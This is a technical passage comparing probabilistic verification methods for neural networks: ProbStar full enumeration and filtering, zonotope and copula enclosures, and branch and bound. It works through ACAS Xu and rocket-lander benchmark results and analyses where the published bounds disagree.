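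For this property the maximum has little practical meaning. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) states that the property applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.961 feet away, the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. An intruder closer than that lies outside both the box and the property, so the network's advice there cannot violate the property. The property leaves the two angles unrestricted, and an angle beyond the ends of its range repeats a direction that the box already contains.

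The choice of standard deviation matters more. If the network fails on the outermost tenth of one half of a single input's range, the probability of failure is 0.0021 with a standard deviation of a third of the half-width, and 0.0132, about six times as high, with a standard deviation of half the half-width. A violation probability from these benchmarks therefore depends on both the network and an assumed distribution centred on the box, and does not estimate how often an aircraft in service would receive bad advice.

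### ACAS Xu with every branch kept

Property 2 says that, in the situation just described, the clear-of-conflict score must not be the highest of the five. Marzari and colleagues report that it fails on 34 of the 45 networks. Goubault and colleagues reproduce nine full-enumeration results for it from the 2023 ProbStar experiments:

| Network | Violation probability | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,424 |
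| 2-2 | 0.0354 | 2,103 |
| 2-9 | 0.000998 | 4,561 |
| 3-1 | 0.0445 | 1,086 |
| 3-6 | 0.0336 | 5,224 |
| 3-7 | 0.00405 | 2,598 |
| 4-1 | 0.00231 | 1,871 |
| 4-7 | 0.0410 | 3,408 |
| 5-3 | 1.82 × 10⁻⁹ | 419 |

A yes-or-no verifier would return "unsafe" for all nine, yet the probabilities span more than seven orders of magnitude. If the numbers are right, this table would be very helpful to an engineer choosing which networks to repair. The 2023 experiments also covered a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Full enumeration gave probabilities of 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ for one property on two networks, and exactly 0 for a second property on both. Computing one of the zero results took more than three and a half hours.

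In the 2025 tool paper, full enumeration for network 1-6 produced 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 (about 21%) reached the unsafe region. The unsafe sets have a combined probability of only 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, about one in 110,000, or an average of about 10⁻¹⁰ per set.

Properties 3 and 4 on networks 1-7 and 1-9 allow a direct check on the integration. Every input in the box violates them, as Goubault and colleagues confirm with guaranteed bounds, so the correct violation probability is the probability mass of the input box. For property 3 on network 1-7, the 2025 value matches this mass. The 2023 value of 0.976871 was too low and fell outside the range of 0.9801 to 0.9804 that the 2023 approximate method gave for the same query. For property 4 on network 1-9, full enumeration already gave the correct 0.989244 in 2023. The early integration was sometimes off by about 1%, and the revised tool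 gets both cases right. Neither case involves tiny probabilities, however, since the average output set here has a probability of about 0.002.

### Running times against yes-or-no tools

Tran and colleagues ran 90 ACAS Xu queries on 16 cores in about 24 hours, with individual queries taking from five seconds to two hours. For three of them, the tool paper sets full enumeration beside a plain Monte Carlo run with 10⁷ samples and three yes-or-no verifiers, including Marabou, a tool based on constraint solving:

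| Tool | Property 2, network 1-6 (s) | Property 3, network 1-7 (s) | Property 4, network 1-9 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarV, full enumeration | 1,287 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Monte Carlo, 10⁷ samples | 223 | 224 | 210 |
| NNV | 13,740 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| Marabou | 167 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| nnenum | 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Marabou and nnenum stop at the first counterexample, so the time they save depends on how easy one is to find. On network 1-6, nnenum took about one eight-hundredth of StarV's time. NNV is the fairer comparison because, like StarV, it searches for all the counterexamples. StarV was about eleven times faster than NNV on the hard query but slower on the two easy ones.

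Monte Carlo sampling is a simple alternative, but it needs more samples the rarer the violation is. The 2023 violation probability for network 5-3 is 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, so sampling would take about 550 million draws on average to find one violation. At the tool paper's sampling speed, that would take more than three hours, while full enumeration took seven minutes. Tran and colleagues argue for ProbStars on the grounds that sampling needs too many draws, and possibly too much memory, when violations are rare. This argument holds only if the integrals over very small polytopes are accurate.

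### The gap on network 1-6

For property 2 on network 1-6, Monte Carlo sampling gave 4 hits in 10⁷ samples, an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. StarV's value of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to about 91 expected hits, and the 2023 value to about 187. If the true expected count were 91, the probability of seeing 4 or fewer hits would be below 10⁻³⁰, so chance cannot explain the difference. Four hits are consistent with a violation probability of roughly 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The tool paper prints the StarV and Monte Carlo values in the same row and does not comment on the gap. The guaranteed range that Goubault and colleagues compute, from 0 to 0.02, contains all three values, so it cannot show which is correct.

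Monte Carlo returned 1 on network 1-7, where StarV returned 0.98657, so the sampler evidently counts violations as a share of the samples inside the box. This difference in conventions changes the result by only about 1%, so it cannot explain the 23-fold gap. The remaining explanations are conjecture.

StarV may overestimate the probability of thin polytopes. A shortcut for handling the extra constraints could easily cause this. Deleting rows enlarges the polytope. Adding a little independent noise to each constraint, a common way to make a covariance matrix invertible, has a similar effect. With noise of standard deviation s, a slab of almost no width would count as though its width were about 0.56s. Across 80,621 thin polytopes, an average excess of about 10⁻¹⁰ per set would be enough to explain StarV's higher figure. Ordinary sampling error in the integrals would be a poor explanation,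 because the main risk with any importance sampler, as Botev notes, is severe underestimation.

The result also halved between 2023 and 2025, although the network and the property stayed the same and the published input masses fit the same Gaussian. With full enumeration, only the arithmetic can vary, so at least one of the two values contains a large integration error. The least probable branches do not account for all of the excess over the Monte Carlo estimate. When StarV discarded improbable branches and kept only 2,662 unsafe sets, its lower bound was still 3.88 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times that estimate.

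The error could also be in the sampler. The tool paper does not state which distribution the sampler draws from, and if the standard deviation were too small, the sampler would rarely draw violating inputs near the edge of the box. The two cases where sampling and StarV agree do not rule this out, because every input in the box violates the property in both, so sampling from any distribution over the box would give a probability of 1.

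Testing network 2-2 with 10⁷ samples would distinguish these explanations in under four minutes. Its 2023 violation probability of 0.035 implies about 350,000 violations, enough to measure the probability to within 0.2%. A large disagreement would point to the sampler or a general fault in the integration, whereas agreement would leave the thin polytopes of network 1-6 as the more likely cause. For network 1-6, the four violating samples belong to at most four identifiable branches, and a sampler confined to a small box around one of those branches could check its integral directly.

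## What is lost when low-probability branches are dropped layer by layer

Most branches in a full enumeration have very low probability. For property 2 on ACAS Xu network 1-6, the 376,352 branches have an average probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. StarV's approximate method discards low-probability branches layer by layer and keeps a running total of their probability. It therefore returns an interval instead of a single number, and on the published benchmarks that interval is often very wide.

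### The filter and its two bounds

The user sets a *filtering threshold* p_f. StarV propagates ProbStars through a layer with an affine map and exact ReLU splits, then computes the probability of each resulting set. It discards every branch whose probability is below p_f and passes the rest to the next layer. Tran and colleagues call this algorithm over-approximate, but each surviving ProbStar is still exact and only the final probability is approximate.

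Let V be the violating inputs in the box, K the inputs in branches that survive to the output, and D the inputs in discarded branches. Apart from boundaries of probability zero, every input in the box lies in either K or D, so

P(V) = P(V ∩ K) + P(V ∩ D).

The verifier computes P(V ∩ K) by intersecting the surviving output sets with the unsafe region, as in full enumeration. It never propagates the inputs in D to the output, so P(V ∩ D) could be anything from 0 to P(D). This gives

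P(V ∩ K) ≤ P(V) ≤ P(V ∩ K) + P(D).

The lower bound is exact if no discarded input violates the property, and the upper bound is exact if every discarded input does. The interval's width is P(D), the discarded probability. The bounds hold whichever branches the filter discards, so a badly chosen threshold makes the interval wide but still valid.

### Why the loss adds up

A branch that the filter discards after layer 2 has no pieces left to discard after layer 3. If D_k is the set of inputs discarded after layer k, then D₁, D₂ and so on do not overlap, and in a network of L layers

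P(D) = P(D₁) + P(D₂) + … + P(D_L).

No weight matrix appears in this sum. A large weight in layer 5 may move the outputs of a branch discarded after layer 2 a long way, but it doesn't change the probability of the inputs in that branch. The probability lost at one layer therefore stays the same through the later layers, and the total grows only when more branches are discarded.

Filtering after every layer discards the same inputs as filtering once at the end of a full enumeration, but takes less computation. Each branch lies inside the earlier branches it came from, so it can't be more probable than any of them. A final branch with probability of at least p_f therefore survives every layer, and a final branch below p_f is gone by the last layer at the latest. P(D) is then the total probability of all final branches with probability below p_f, so anyone who has run a full enumeration and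 stored the branch probabilities can compute the interval for any threshold without running the filter.

In the two-layer example, the branches with both or neither of the neurons active have probability 0.3509 each, and the two branches with one active neuron have probability 0.1464 each. With p_f = 0.2, the filter discards the two branches with one active neuron, which have a combined probability of 0.293. The violating rectangle lies entirely in the branch with both neurons active, so the lower bound equals the true value, 0.0653. The upper bound adds the discarded 0.293, which gives an interval of about [0.065, 0.358]. All of the extra width is spurious because the discarded branches violate the property only at single corner points.

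The interval changes in jumps as the threshold p_f varies. If p_f is below 0.146, the filter discards nothing and the answer is exact. If p_f is above 0.351, the filter discards every branch and the interval is [0, 0.9946], which shows only that the violation probability is no larger than the input mass.

### How the triangle relaxation differs

With the triangle relaxation, by contrast, later weights can magnify the error. In the example, the input (0, 0) gives y₂ = 0, but the relaxation allows each neuron to output up to 1.5 there, so the relaxed y₂ can reach 3. Over the whole box, the true maximum of y₂ is 4 and the relaxed maximum is 5.

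Suppose a third layer contains the neuron ReLU(10y₂ − 40), and the property fails when this neuron's output is 5 or more. The true output is always 0, since y₂ never exceeds 4. In the relaxed network, the neuron's input ranges from −40 to 10, and the triangle relaxation allows any output up to 2y₂. The relaxed y₂ can be as high as x₁ + 3, so an output of 5 is possible in the relaxed network whenever x₁ ≥ −0.5. The resulting bounds on the violation probability are 0 and 0.770. If the weight and bias are ten times larger, the neuron's true output is still always 0, but the relaxed network can reach 5 from every input in the box, and the upper bound rises to 0.9946.

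The filter with p_f = 0.2 gives [0, 0.293] in both cases. The new neuron is never active, so it splits none of the surviving branches and adds nothing to the discarded probability.

Filtering also avoids the triangle's extra variables, which have no distribution. But the triangle relaxation can prove that the violation probability is zero if the relaxed outputs miss the unsafe region altogether. Filtering can't prove this once it has discarded anything, because its upper bound is then at least P(D).

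### A fixed threshold in a deeper network

Each added layer can split branches further, and each split divides a branch's probability between its pieces. The total probability stays equal to the input mass, so the average per branch falls as the number of branches grows. Once that average is below the threshold p_f, the typical branch is dropped.

A simple model shows how quickly the loss can grow. Suppose that every branch splits once in each layer, with 90% of its probability going to one piece and 10% to the other, and that the total probability is 1. After n layers, a branch that has taken the smaller piece j times has probability 0.1^j × 0.9^(n−j). With p_f = 10⁻⁵, the results are:

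| Layers | Branches without filtering | Branches kept | Discarded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 386 | 0.2% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 6,196 | 4.3% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 4,526 | 35% |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 10,701 | 58% |

Bringing the loss at 40 layers back to about 4% would require lowering the threshold to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the verifier would then have to keep 23 million branches. If every split is even, all branches survive through layer 16, where each has a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, but the filter discards them all after layer 17 because their probabilities are below 10⁻⁵.

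Real networks are less regular and probably lose less probability. As the polytope of a branch shrinks, fewer neurons change sign inside it, so small branches tend to split less often than large ones. In any network, though, adding a layer can split the surviving branches further but cannot bring back a discarded one, so with a fixed threshold P(D) can only stay the same or rise. Time steps in a control loop act like extra layers, because the network runs again on the surviving sets at each step.

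In return, dropping branches with probability below p_f puts a firm limit on memory, which full enumeration lacks. Each remaining branch has a probability of at least p_f, so their number cannot exceed the input mass divided by p_f. For property 2 and a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the limit is 98,657 branches, regardless of the network's depth.

### ACAS Xu at a threshold of 10⁻⁵

For property 2 on network 1-6, the tool paper by Tran and colleagues reports both methods side by side:

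| | Full enumeration | p_f = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Output sets | 376,352 | 4,874 |
| Sets that reach the unsafe region | 80,621 | 2,662 |
| Violation probability | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538 |
| Time (s) | 1,287 | 228 |

The interval is 0.0538 wide. Each discarded branch had a probability below 10⁻⁵, so the filter must have discarded at least 5,383 branches. It could have discarded as many as 371,478, the number of output sets missing from the filtered run. The remaining 1.3% of branches contain about 95% of the input probability mass.

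Filtering cut the number of output sets by a factor of 77 but the running time by a factor of only 5.6. The filter needs an integral for every ProbStar after every layer, while full enumeration needs one only for each output set that reaches the unsafe region. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may take a lot of computation, and report an overall speed-up of up to ten times.

The upper bound is nearly 6,000 times the full-enumeration value because it counts all the probability mass of the discarded branches as violating. If the full-enumeration figures are right, violations in those branches have a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly one part in 10,000 of that mass.

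Goubault and colleagues list the 2023 results for nine networks on the same property. The table below orders the networks by how long full enumeration took, which roughly indicates how many branches each has. The last column shows the lower bound divided by the full-enumeration value.

| Network | Full enumeration (s) | Filtered (s) | Interval at p_f = 10⁻⁵ | Discarded probability | Share of violations kept |
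|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-3 | 419 | 140 | [1.59 × 10⁻⁹, 0.0326] | 3.3% | 87% |
| 3-1 | 1,086 | 203 | [0.0305, 0.0726] | 4.2% | 68% |
| 1-6 | 1,424 | 207 | [2.8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.0528] | 5.3% | 15% |
| 4-1 | 1,871 | 305 | [0.00104, 0.0716] | 7.1% | 45% |
| 2-2 | 2,103 | 299 | [0.0195, 0.094] | 7.5% | 55% |
| 3-7 | 2,598 | 331 | [0.00232, 0.075] | 7.3% | 57% |
| 4-7 | 3,408 | 419 | [0.0208, 0.1081] | 8.7% | 51% |
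| 2-9 | 4,561 | 505 | [0.000255, 0.107] | 10.7% | 26% |
| 3-6 | 5,224 | 452 | [0.0208, 0.1069] | 8.6% | 62% |

The identical lower bounds for networks 4-7 and 3-6 may be a copying error in the published figures.

The discarded probability rises almost steadily down the table, as expected if it depends on the number of branches. All nine networks have the same architecture and input box, so the differences come from how finely each network divides that box.

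The intervals are too wide to rank the networks. All nine contain the values from 0.0305 to 0.0326, so the filtered runs are consistent with every network having the same violation probability of about 3%. Full enumeration gives probabilities that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. An engineer deciding which network to repair first would learn from the filtered run that 3-1 has a violation probability of at least 3% and 5-3 has one of at most 3.3%, which does not show which is higher.

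Violations are also overrepresented in the low-probability branches. On network 3-1, the filter discarded about 4% of the input mass but almost a third of the violating mass. If the full-enumeration value is accurate, a third of the discarded inputs violate the property, compared with 3% of those the filter kept. One plausible reason is that many violating inputs lie towards the edge of the box, where the Gaussian density is low and even large branches have little probability.

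The main argument for using ProbStars instead of sampling is that they can handle rare violations, but the filtered upper bound is weakest when violations are rare. On network 5-3, it is about 18 million times the full-enumeration value. A thousand random draws would take a fraction of a second, and if none of them violated the property, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 0.3%, a tenth of the filtered bound. That limit is statistical and could be wrong one time in twenty, while the filtered bound is certain if the integrals are accurate. For a network like this, the filter is more useful for its lower bound, which shows that violations exist and have a probability of at least 1.59 × 10⁻⁹.

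A verifier could tighten the upper bound by pushing each discarded branch through the remaining layers with a triangle relaxation, a step that Tran and colleagues do not describe. Few neurons change sign over such a small polytope, so the relaxation should be fairly tight, and any branch whose relaxed outputs miss the unsafe region could be left out of the upper bound. On network 1-6, 79% of the branches in the full enumeration never reach the unsafe region, so there is plenty of mass to remove. Each discarded branch would need at least one more relaxed pass, which would use up some of the time that filtering saves.

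### The rocket lander

For the rocket-landing networks, property 1 covers situations where the rocket's tilt angle is between −20° and −6° and its angular velocity is negative. At least one of two control outputs must then be negative, to keep the rocket from tilting to the right. A violation therefore requires both outputs to be non-negative, which is a single polytope. Property 2 is similar. Goubault and colleagues give these figures from the 2023 experiments:

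| Property, network | Full enumeration | Interval at p_f = 10⁻⁵ | Time: full, filtered (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, network 0 | 7.98 × 10⁻⁸ | [4.15 × 10⁻⁹, 0.0675] | 5,904, 1,159 |
| 1, network 1 | 8.68 × 10⁻⁸ | [0, 0.0536] | 5,164, 1,230 |
| 2, network 0 | 0 | [0, 0.1053] | 13,133, 2,216 |
| 2, network 1 | 0 | [0, 0.0162] | 1,496, 449 |

On network 0, the filter kept about 5% of the violating mass for property 1, and the upper bound is about 850,000 times the full-enumeration value. On network 1, the filter discarded every violating branch. The filtered result for that query, [0, 0.0536], has the same form as the results for property 2, where full enumeration found no violation. With this threshold, the approximate method cannot determine whether a violation exists, so a user would also have to run an ordinary star verifier, which can.

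These queries need a far smaller threshold. For the upper bound to be within a factor of two of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the total probability of all discarded branches must be below 8 × 10⁻⁸. At a threshold of 10⁻⁵, a single discarded branch can have more than a hundred times that probability. In general, filtering gives a useful upper bound only if the total discarded probability is small compared with the violation probability, which the user does not know in advance.

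### What the experiments show about depth

The ProbStar experiments on these two benchmarks do not isolate the effect of depth on the lost probability. Depth is fixed within each benchmark, and the number of inputs and the layer widths also differ between them. The ranges of lost probability mostly overlap, at 1.6% to 10.5% for the rocket lander and 3.3% to 10.7% for property 2 on ACAS Xu.

The evidence for the effect of branch count is better. Across the four rocket-lander queries, the discarded probability increases with the running time of full enumeration, from 1.6% at 1,496 seconds to 10.5% at 13,133 seconds. The nine ACAS Xu networks follow nearly the same pattern. Depth multiplies the number of branches, so it should have a similar effect, but this is inferred from the argument above, not measured.

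Measuring the loss at each depth directly would take little compute. StarV has to add up the discarded probability layer by layer anyway, so it could print the running total after each one. Because filtering at every layer gives the same result as filtering once at the end, the total after layer 3 is the loss for a network made of only the first three layers. One four-minute run on network 1-6 would therefore give the loss at six depths with the same weights and inputs.

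### When the interval excludes the right answer

The bounds are valid only if the integrals are accurate, and some published intervals are wrong. For property 3 on network 1-7, the correct probability is the input mass, 0.986574. With p_f = 10⁻⁵, Tran and colleagues report 190 output sets instead of 500 and an interval of 0.984972 to 0.985307. The correct value exceeds the upper bound by 0.0013, nearly four times the interval's width.

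The 2023 figures follow the same pattern. The interval for that query was 0.9801 to 0.9804, and for property 4 on network 1-9 it was 0.9796 to 0.98, where the correct value is 0.989244. In the 2025 run on network 1-9, the filter kept 142 of 471 sets, and both ends of the interval match the correct value to six digits. So the filter can remove more than two thirds of the branches with almost no loss of accuracy when their probability is low enough. In such easy cases, however, it saves little time, taking 5.4 seconds instead of 7.2.

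Tran and colleagues do not discuss the missing 0.0013 of probability on network 1-7. If all the integrals were accurate, the kept and discarded probabilities would add up to the input mass. Filtering may cause the shortfall by turning random integration error into a consistent bias. If the integration routine badly underestimates a branch's probability, the filter discards the branch because it looks small and adds the same underestimate to the running total of discarded probability. An overestimate has no matching effect, because it only makes the filter keep a branch it might have discarded. In the worst case, the routine returns zero for a branch with substantial probability, and the branch disappears without widening the interval.

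This explanation is a conjecture, but changing the arithmetic would protect against the problem whatever its cause. The verifier can subtract the total probability of the surviving branches from the input mass instead of adding up the probabilities of the discarded branches. When the inputs are independent, it can compute the input mass almost exactly. Underestimating a surviving branch's probability then makes the upper bound too high instead of too low, which is the safe direction. The filter already computes the probability of every surviving branch, so the subtraction requires no further probability estimates.

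For property 3 on network 1-7, the discarded probability becomes 0.0016 instead of 0.0003. The interval becomes [0.984972, 0.986574], which contains the correct value. The same change turns the 2023 intervals for the two easy queries into [0.9801, 0.9866] and [0.9796, 0.9892], which also contain the correct values.

Accounting for the discarded branches, by subtraction or otherwise, cannot correct integrals that are too large, because an inflated integral raises the lower bound directly. This may be the problem for property 2 on network 1-6, where StarV's results are far above the Monte Carlo estimate.

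## Methods that give guaranteed probability bounds (2024 to 2026)

StarV computes a violation probability using integrals with no error bound and a Gaussian that the user has to choose. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) presents a method that accepts arbitrary input distributions, including ones that the user knows only roughly, and returns a guaranteed interval, called an enclosure, instead of an estimate. Branch-and-bound verifiers also return enclosures, but they choose how to divide the inputs based on the network and the property.

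### Inputs known only roughly

A sensor may have random noise plus a fixed offset that lies between two limits. No single Gaussian describes the reading, because the offset has no distribution. The same problem arises when an engineer knows only a range for a standard deviation. In the two-layer example, the property fails when x₁ ≥ 1. If the standard deviation of x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.66, the probability that x₁ ≥ 1 can be anything from 0.023 to 0.065.

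Goubault and Putot describe such an input by a p-box, a pair of distribution functions that bound the unknown true one from below and above. They then approximate the p-box by a Dempster-Shafer structure, a finite list of intervals with weights that add up to 1. The probability in each weight may be distributed in any way within its interval, and the intervals may overlap.

One of their examples has six intervals: [−1, 0.25] with weight 0.1, [−0.5, 0.5] with 0.2, [0.25, 1] with 0.3, [0.5, 1] with 0.1, [0.5, 2] with 0.1, and [1, 2] with 0.2. The lower bound on the probability that X ≤ 0.4 is the total weight of the intervals that lie entirely below 0.4, which is 0.1, and the upper bound is the total weight of all intervals that reach below 0.4, which is 0.6.

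### Pushing weighted zonotopes through a network

For a network with several independent inputs, the method works as follows:

1. Cut the range of each input into weighted intervals.
2. Take one interval from each input to form a box, and multiply their weights to get the weight of the box. Repeat for every combination.
3. Treat each box as a zonotope and push it through the layers.
4. Add the weights of the zonotopes that end up entirely inside the unsafe region to get the lower bound, and the weights of all those that touch it to get the upper bound.

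Affine layers act exactly on a zonotope, as on any star set. If a ReLU's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the method replaces max(0, z) with

λz − λl/2 − (λl/2)ε, where λ = u/(u − l)

and ε is a new variable between −1 and 1. This is a sloping strip that contains the ReLU curve. The new variable has no distribution, but it doesn't need one here. The probability is already in the weight of the box, and ε only affects whether the zonotope touches the unsafe region.

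In the two-layer example, suppose both inputs are uniform and the method cuts each range in half, which gives four boxes of weight 0.25. For the box with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the first neuron receives values from −1 to 2, so λ = 2/3, and the second receives values from 0 to 3, so its ReLU changes nothing. The resulting zonotope allows y₂ to range from 0 to 4.33, so it partly overlaps the unsafe region y₂ ≥ 2. The other box with positive x₁ gives the same range for y₂, and the two boxes with negative x₁ give values of at most 1. The enclosure of the unsafe probability is therefore [0, 0.5], which matches the published result and contains the true value of 0.25.

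With 10, 100 and 1,000 intervals for each input, Goubault and Putot obtain probability bounds of [0.2, 0.3], [0.25, 0.26] and [0.25, 0.251]. The last run uses a million zonotopes and takes three seconds. A simpler version of the method keeps a separate list of weighted intervals for each neuron instead of forming boxes. This discards the information that both neurons depend on the same two inputs, so even with 1,000 intervals the bounds are [0.062, 0.502].

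Unlike ProbStars, this approach does not need to integrate over polytopes, because its weights are products of one-dimensional probabilities. However, its output sets are approximate, and the width of the enclosure equals the total weight of the zonotopes that straddle the boundary of the unsafe region.

### Results on ACAS Xu and the rocket lander

For property 2 on ACAS Xu, Goubault and Putot divide the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which gives 600,000 zonotopes. On network 1-6 they obtain probability bounds of [0, 0.020] in 46 seconds. The filtered ProbStar run from 2023 took more than four times as long, and its upper bound was more than twice as high. On the rocket lander (property 1, network 0), they obtain [0, 0.034] in 78 seconds, about fifteen times as fast as the ProbStar filter and with half its upper bound. Their upper bounds are lower than ProbStar's on all four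 rocket-lander queries.

The speed comparison uses the published ProbStar times, which come from a slightly more powerful computer running one to eight cores. When Goubault and Putot reran a few of the ProbStar analyses on their own machine, these took 7 to 10 times as long as published on one core and 1.5 to 3.5 times as long on four and eight cores, so their advantage would probably be larger on equal hardware. But they chose the cuts by hand, and the 46 seconds don't include the time it took to find good ones. They also tried an automatic procedure on network 1-6, which starts from a single box and refines the most sensitive inputs. It reached [0, 0.0276] in 112 seconds, still faster than the filtered ProbStar run, with cuts of 5, 81, 38, 5 and 5, close to the manual ones.

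The zonotope enclosure is narrower than the filtered ProbStar interval on only three of the nine ACAS Xu networks (1-6, 2-9 and 4-1). Its lower bound is exactly 0 on 1-6, 2-9 and 5-3, so the method cannot show that any violation exists for these networks.

Fixing this with finer cuts takes many more zonotopes. In the two-layer example, intervals ten times finer make the enclosure ten times narrower but need 100 times as many zonotopes. If a five-input network behaves the same way, each additional decimal place of precision needs 100,000 times as many.

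### Why the zonotope method gives [1, 1]

On the two ACAS Xu queries that every input in the box violates, Goubault and Putot obtain [1, 1], while full enumeration in the revised StarV gives about 0.99, the probability that the input lies in the box. Both answers are correct. They differ because StarV leaves out the tails of the Gaussian, whereas the zonotope method of Goubault and Putot needs bounded inputs and weights that add up to 1, so it must place the tail probability inside the box.

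The two-layer example suggests that the method moves the probability in each tail to the nearest end of the range. The published lower bound on the probability that y₁ ≤ −2 is positive, although the condition holds only on one edge of the box (x₂ = 1 and x₁ ≥ 1), which has no area. Moving the tails this way would give the edge a probability of 0.00135 × 0.0668, or about 0.00009, which is within the published enclosure of 0.00006 to 0.00011.

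Moving the tails this way would model a sensor well if its readings saturate at the ends of their range. It also makes the two methods bound slightly different quantities. On ACAS Xu the difference can be as large as 0.0134, which is more than the full-enumeration value for five of the nine networks.

### Dependent inputs

Multiplying the weights in step 2 is valid only for independent inputs. ProbStars allow correlated inputs, but only Gaussian ones. In later work with Francesc Pifarré-Esquerda, Goubault and colleagues handle other kinds of dependence with a copula, a function that describes the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution function can be written as C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)), where the Fᵢ are the individual distribution functions and C is the copula.

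Suppose one input's interval runs from quantile a to b and another's from quantile c to d. The weight of the box is then

C(b, d) − C(a, d) − C(b, c) + C(a, c).

For independent inputs, C(u, v) = uv, so the box's weight reduces to (b − a)(d − c). If the two inputs always rise and fall together, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v. In that case, cutting each range at its median gives the low-low and high-high boxes weight 0.5 each and the two mixed boxes weight 0.

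The copula method propagates weighted intervals rather than zonotopes. At each layer it records which combinations of input intervals led to each output interval and adds their weights, so it tracks the dependence between neurons. ReLUs send all negative values to 0, and a copula is not unique where probability is concentrated at one point. To handle this, the method merges all the negative parts into a single interval at 0, which is valid but loses precision.

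In the two-layer example with uniform inputs and 1,000 intervals, the copula method gives [0.248, 0.252], nearly as good as zonotopes. With Gaussian inputs it gives [0.064, 0.093], about 29 times as wide as the zonotope enclosure. Goubault and colleagues call the performance "on par" with zonotopes, which seems fair only for the uniform case.

The copula method's main advantage is that it works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which StarV's probabilistic mode can't handle. Goubault and colleagues applied it to sigmoid networks of one to eight layers that imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. The inputs are the positions of two trains and the speed of the moving one, and the method bounds the probability that the network advises braking, including scenarios where braking is always or never warranted. The user has to know the copula exactly, and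 the interval arithmetic gives looser bounds as networks get deeper.

### Splitting the input space with branch and bound

A fixed grid spends as much effort on boxes far from the edge of the unsafe region as on boxes next to it. Branch and bound is a search method that subdivides only the boxes it can't yet decide. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with the whole input space as one box and the trivial bounds 0 and 1. In each round, the algorithm:

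- takes a batch of the undecided boxes with the highest probability;
- bounds the network's output on each with CROWN, a fast method that encloses the output between two linear functions of the input;
- adds the probability of every box that certainly satisfies the property to the lower bound on safety, and subtracts the probability of every box that certainly violates it from the upper bound;
- splits the remaining boxes in two.

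The true probability lies between the algorithm's lower and upper bounds after every round because the boxes don't overlap and CROWN's bounds are valid. A user can therefore stop at any time. The soundness proof doesn't cover floating-point rounding, which the implementation ignores.

Boetius and colleagues also prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability under four conditions. The output bounds must tighten as a box shrinks, which CROWN's do. The algorithm must keep splitting every input, and it must eventually select every box with positive probability. The output must also have zero probability of landing exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. ReLU networks can violate the last condition. In the two-layer example, the output is exactly (0, 0) with probability 0.35, so any property whose boundary passes through the origin fails this condition. Boetius and colleagues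 suggest shifting the boundary slightly.

Their fastest rule for choosing which input to split doesn't meet the second condition, so the convergence proof doesn't apply to it. Splitting the longest side of the box every few rounds restores the convergence guarantee and is about as fast.

The method accepts any distribution for which the probability of a box has a closed form, including discrete variables, mixtures and Bayesian networks (models that build a joint distribution from conditional ones). For correlated Gaussians, the user adds a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent standard normals into the correlated inputs. The algorithm also handles unbounded inputs without cutting off the tails, by splitting the range at 0 and then at 1, 2, 4 and so on.

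On ACAS Xu property 2, Boetius and colleagues used uniformly distributed inputs and an ordinary desktop computer without a GPU:

| Network | Exact violation rate | After 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 1.43% | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4-9 | 0.15% | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| 5-8 | 2.20% | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

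An exact counting tool needed between 4.5 and 12.5 hours for the same three networks. The bounds tighten quickly at first and then slowly. On network 4-3, sixty times as much computation reduces the interval's width from 1.65 to 0.63 percentage points. Boetius and colleagues don't compare their method with ProbStars, and these figures can't be compared with the Gaussian ones because the input distribution is different.

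The approach works best with few inputs. On 125 robustness queries that varied only two of the ACAS Xu inputs, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool that divides the input space into polytopes. On a fairness benchmark made from US census data, it solved each instance with up to seven inputs within half an hour but ran out of time at eight. Network size hardly affected the running time in that benchmark, even with 10,000 neurons in a layer, unlike with full enumeration. But the larger networks were no more accurate than the small ones on this task, so their decision boundaries may have been equally simple.

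### Splitting on neurons

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits neurons instead of inputs. Each split divides a subproblem into a case where one chosen ReLU is active and a case where it is inactive, as in a ProbStar. However, BaB-prob doesn't split every neuron, and it bounds the unsplit ones with linear functions of the network's input. These bounds add no variables that lack a distribution, so the probability of a subproblem lies between the probabilities of two polytopes.

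In the two-layer example, the triangle relaxation gives bounds of 0.065 and 0.929 before any split. If BaB-prob splits the first neuron, the upper bound on y₂ becomes 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1.5 when that neuron is active and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5 when it isn't. The polytopes where these bounds reach 2 have a total probability of about 0.31. Splitting the second neuron as well leaves nothing to approximate, so both bounds become 0.065. The subproblems are then the four branches of full enumeration.

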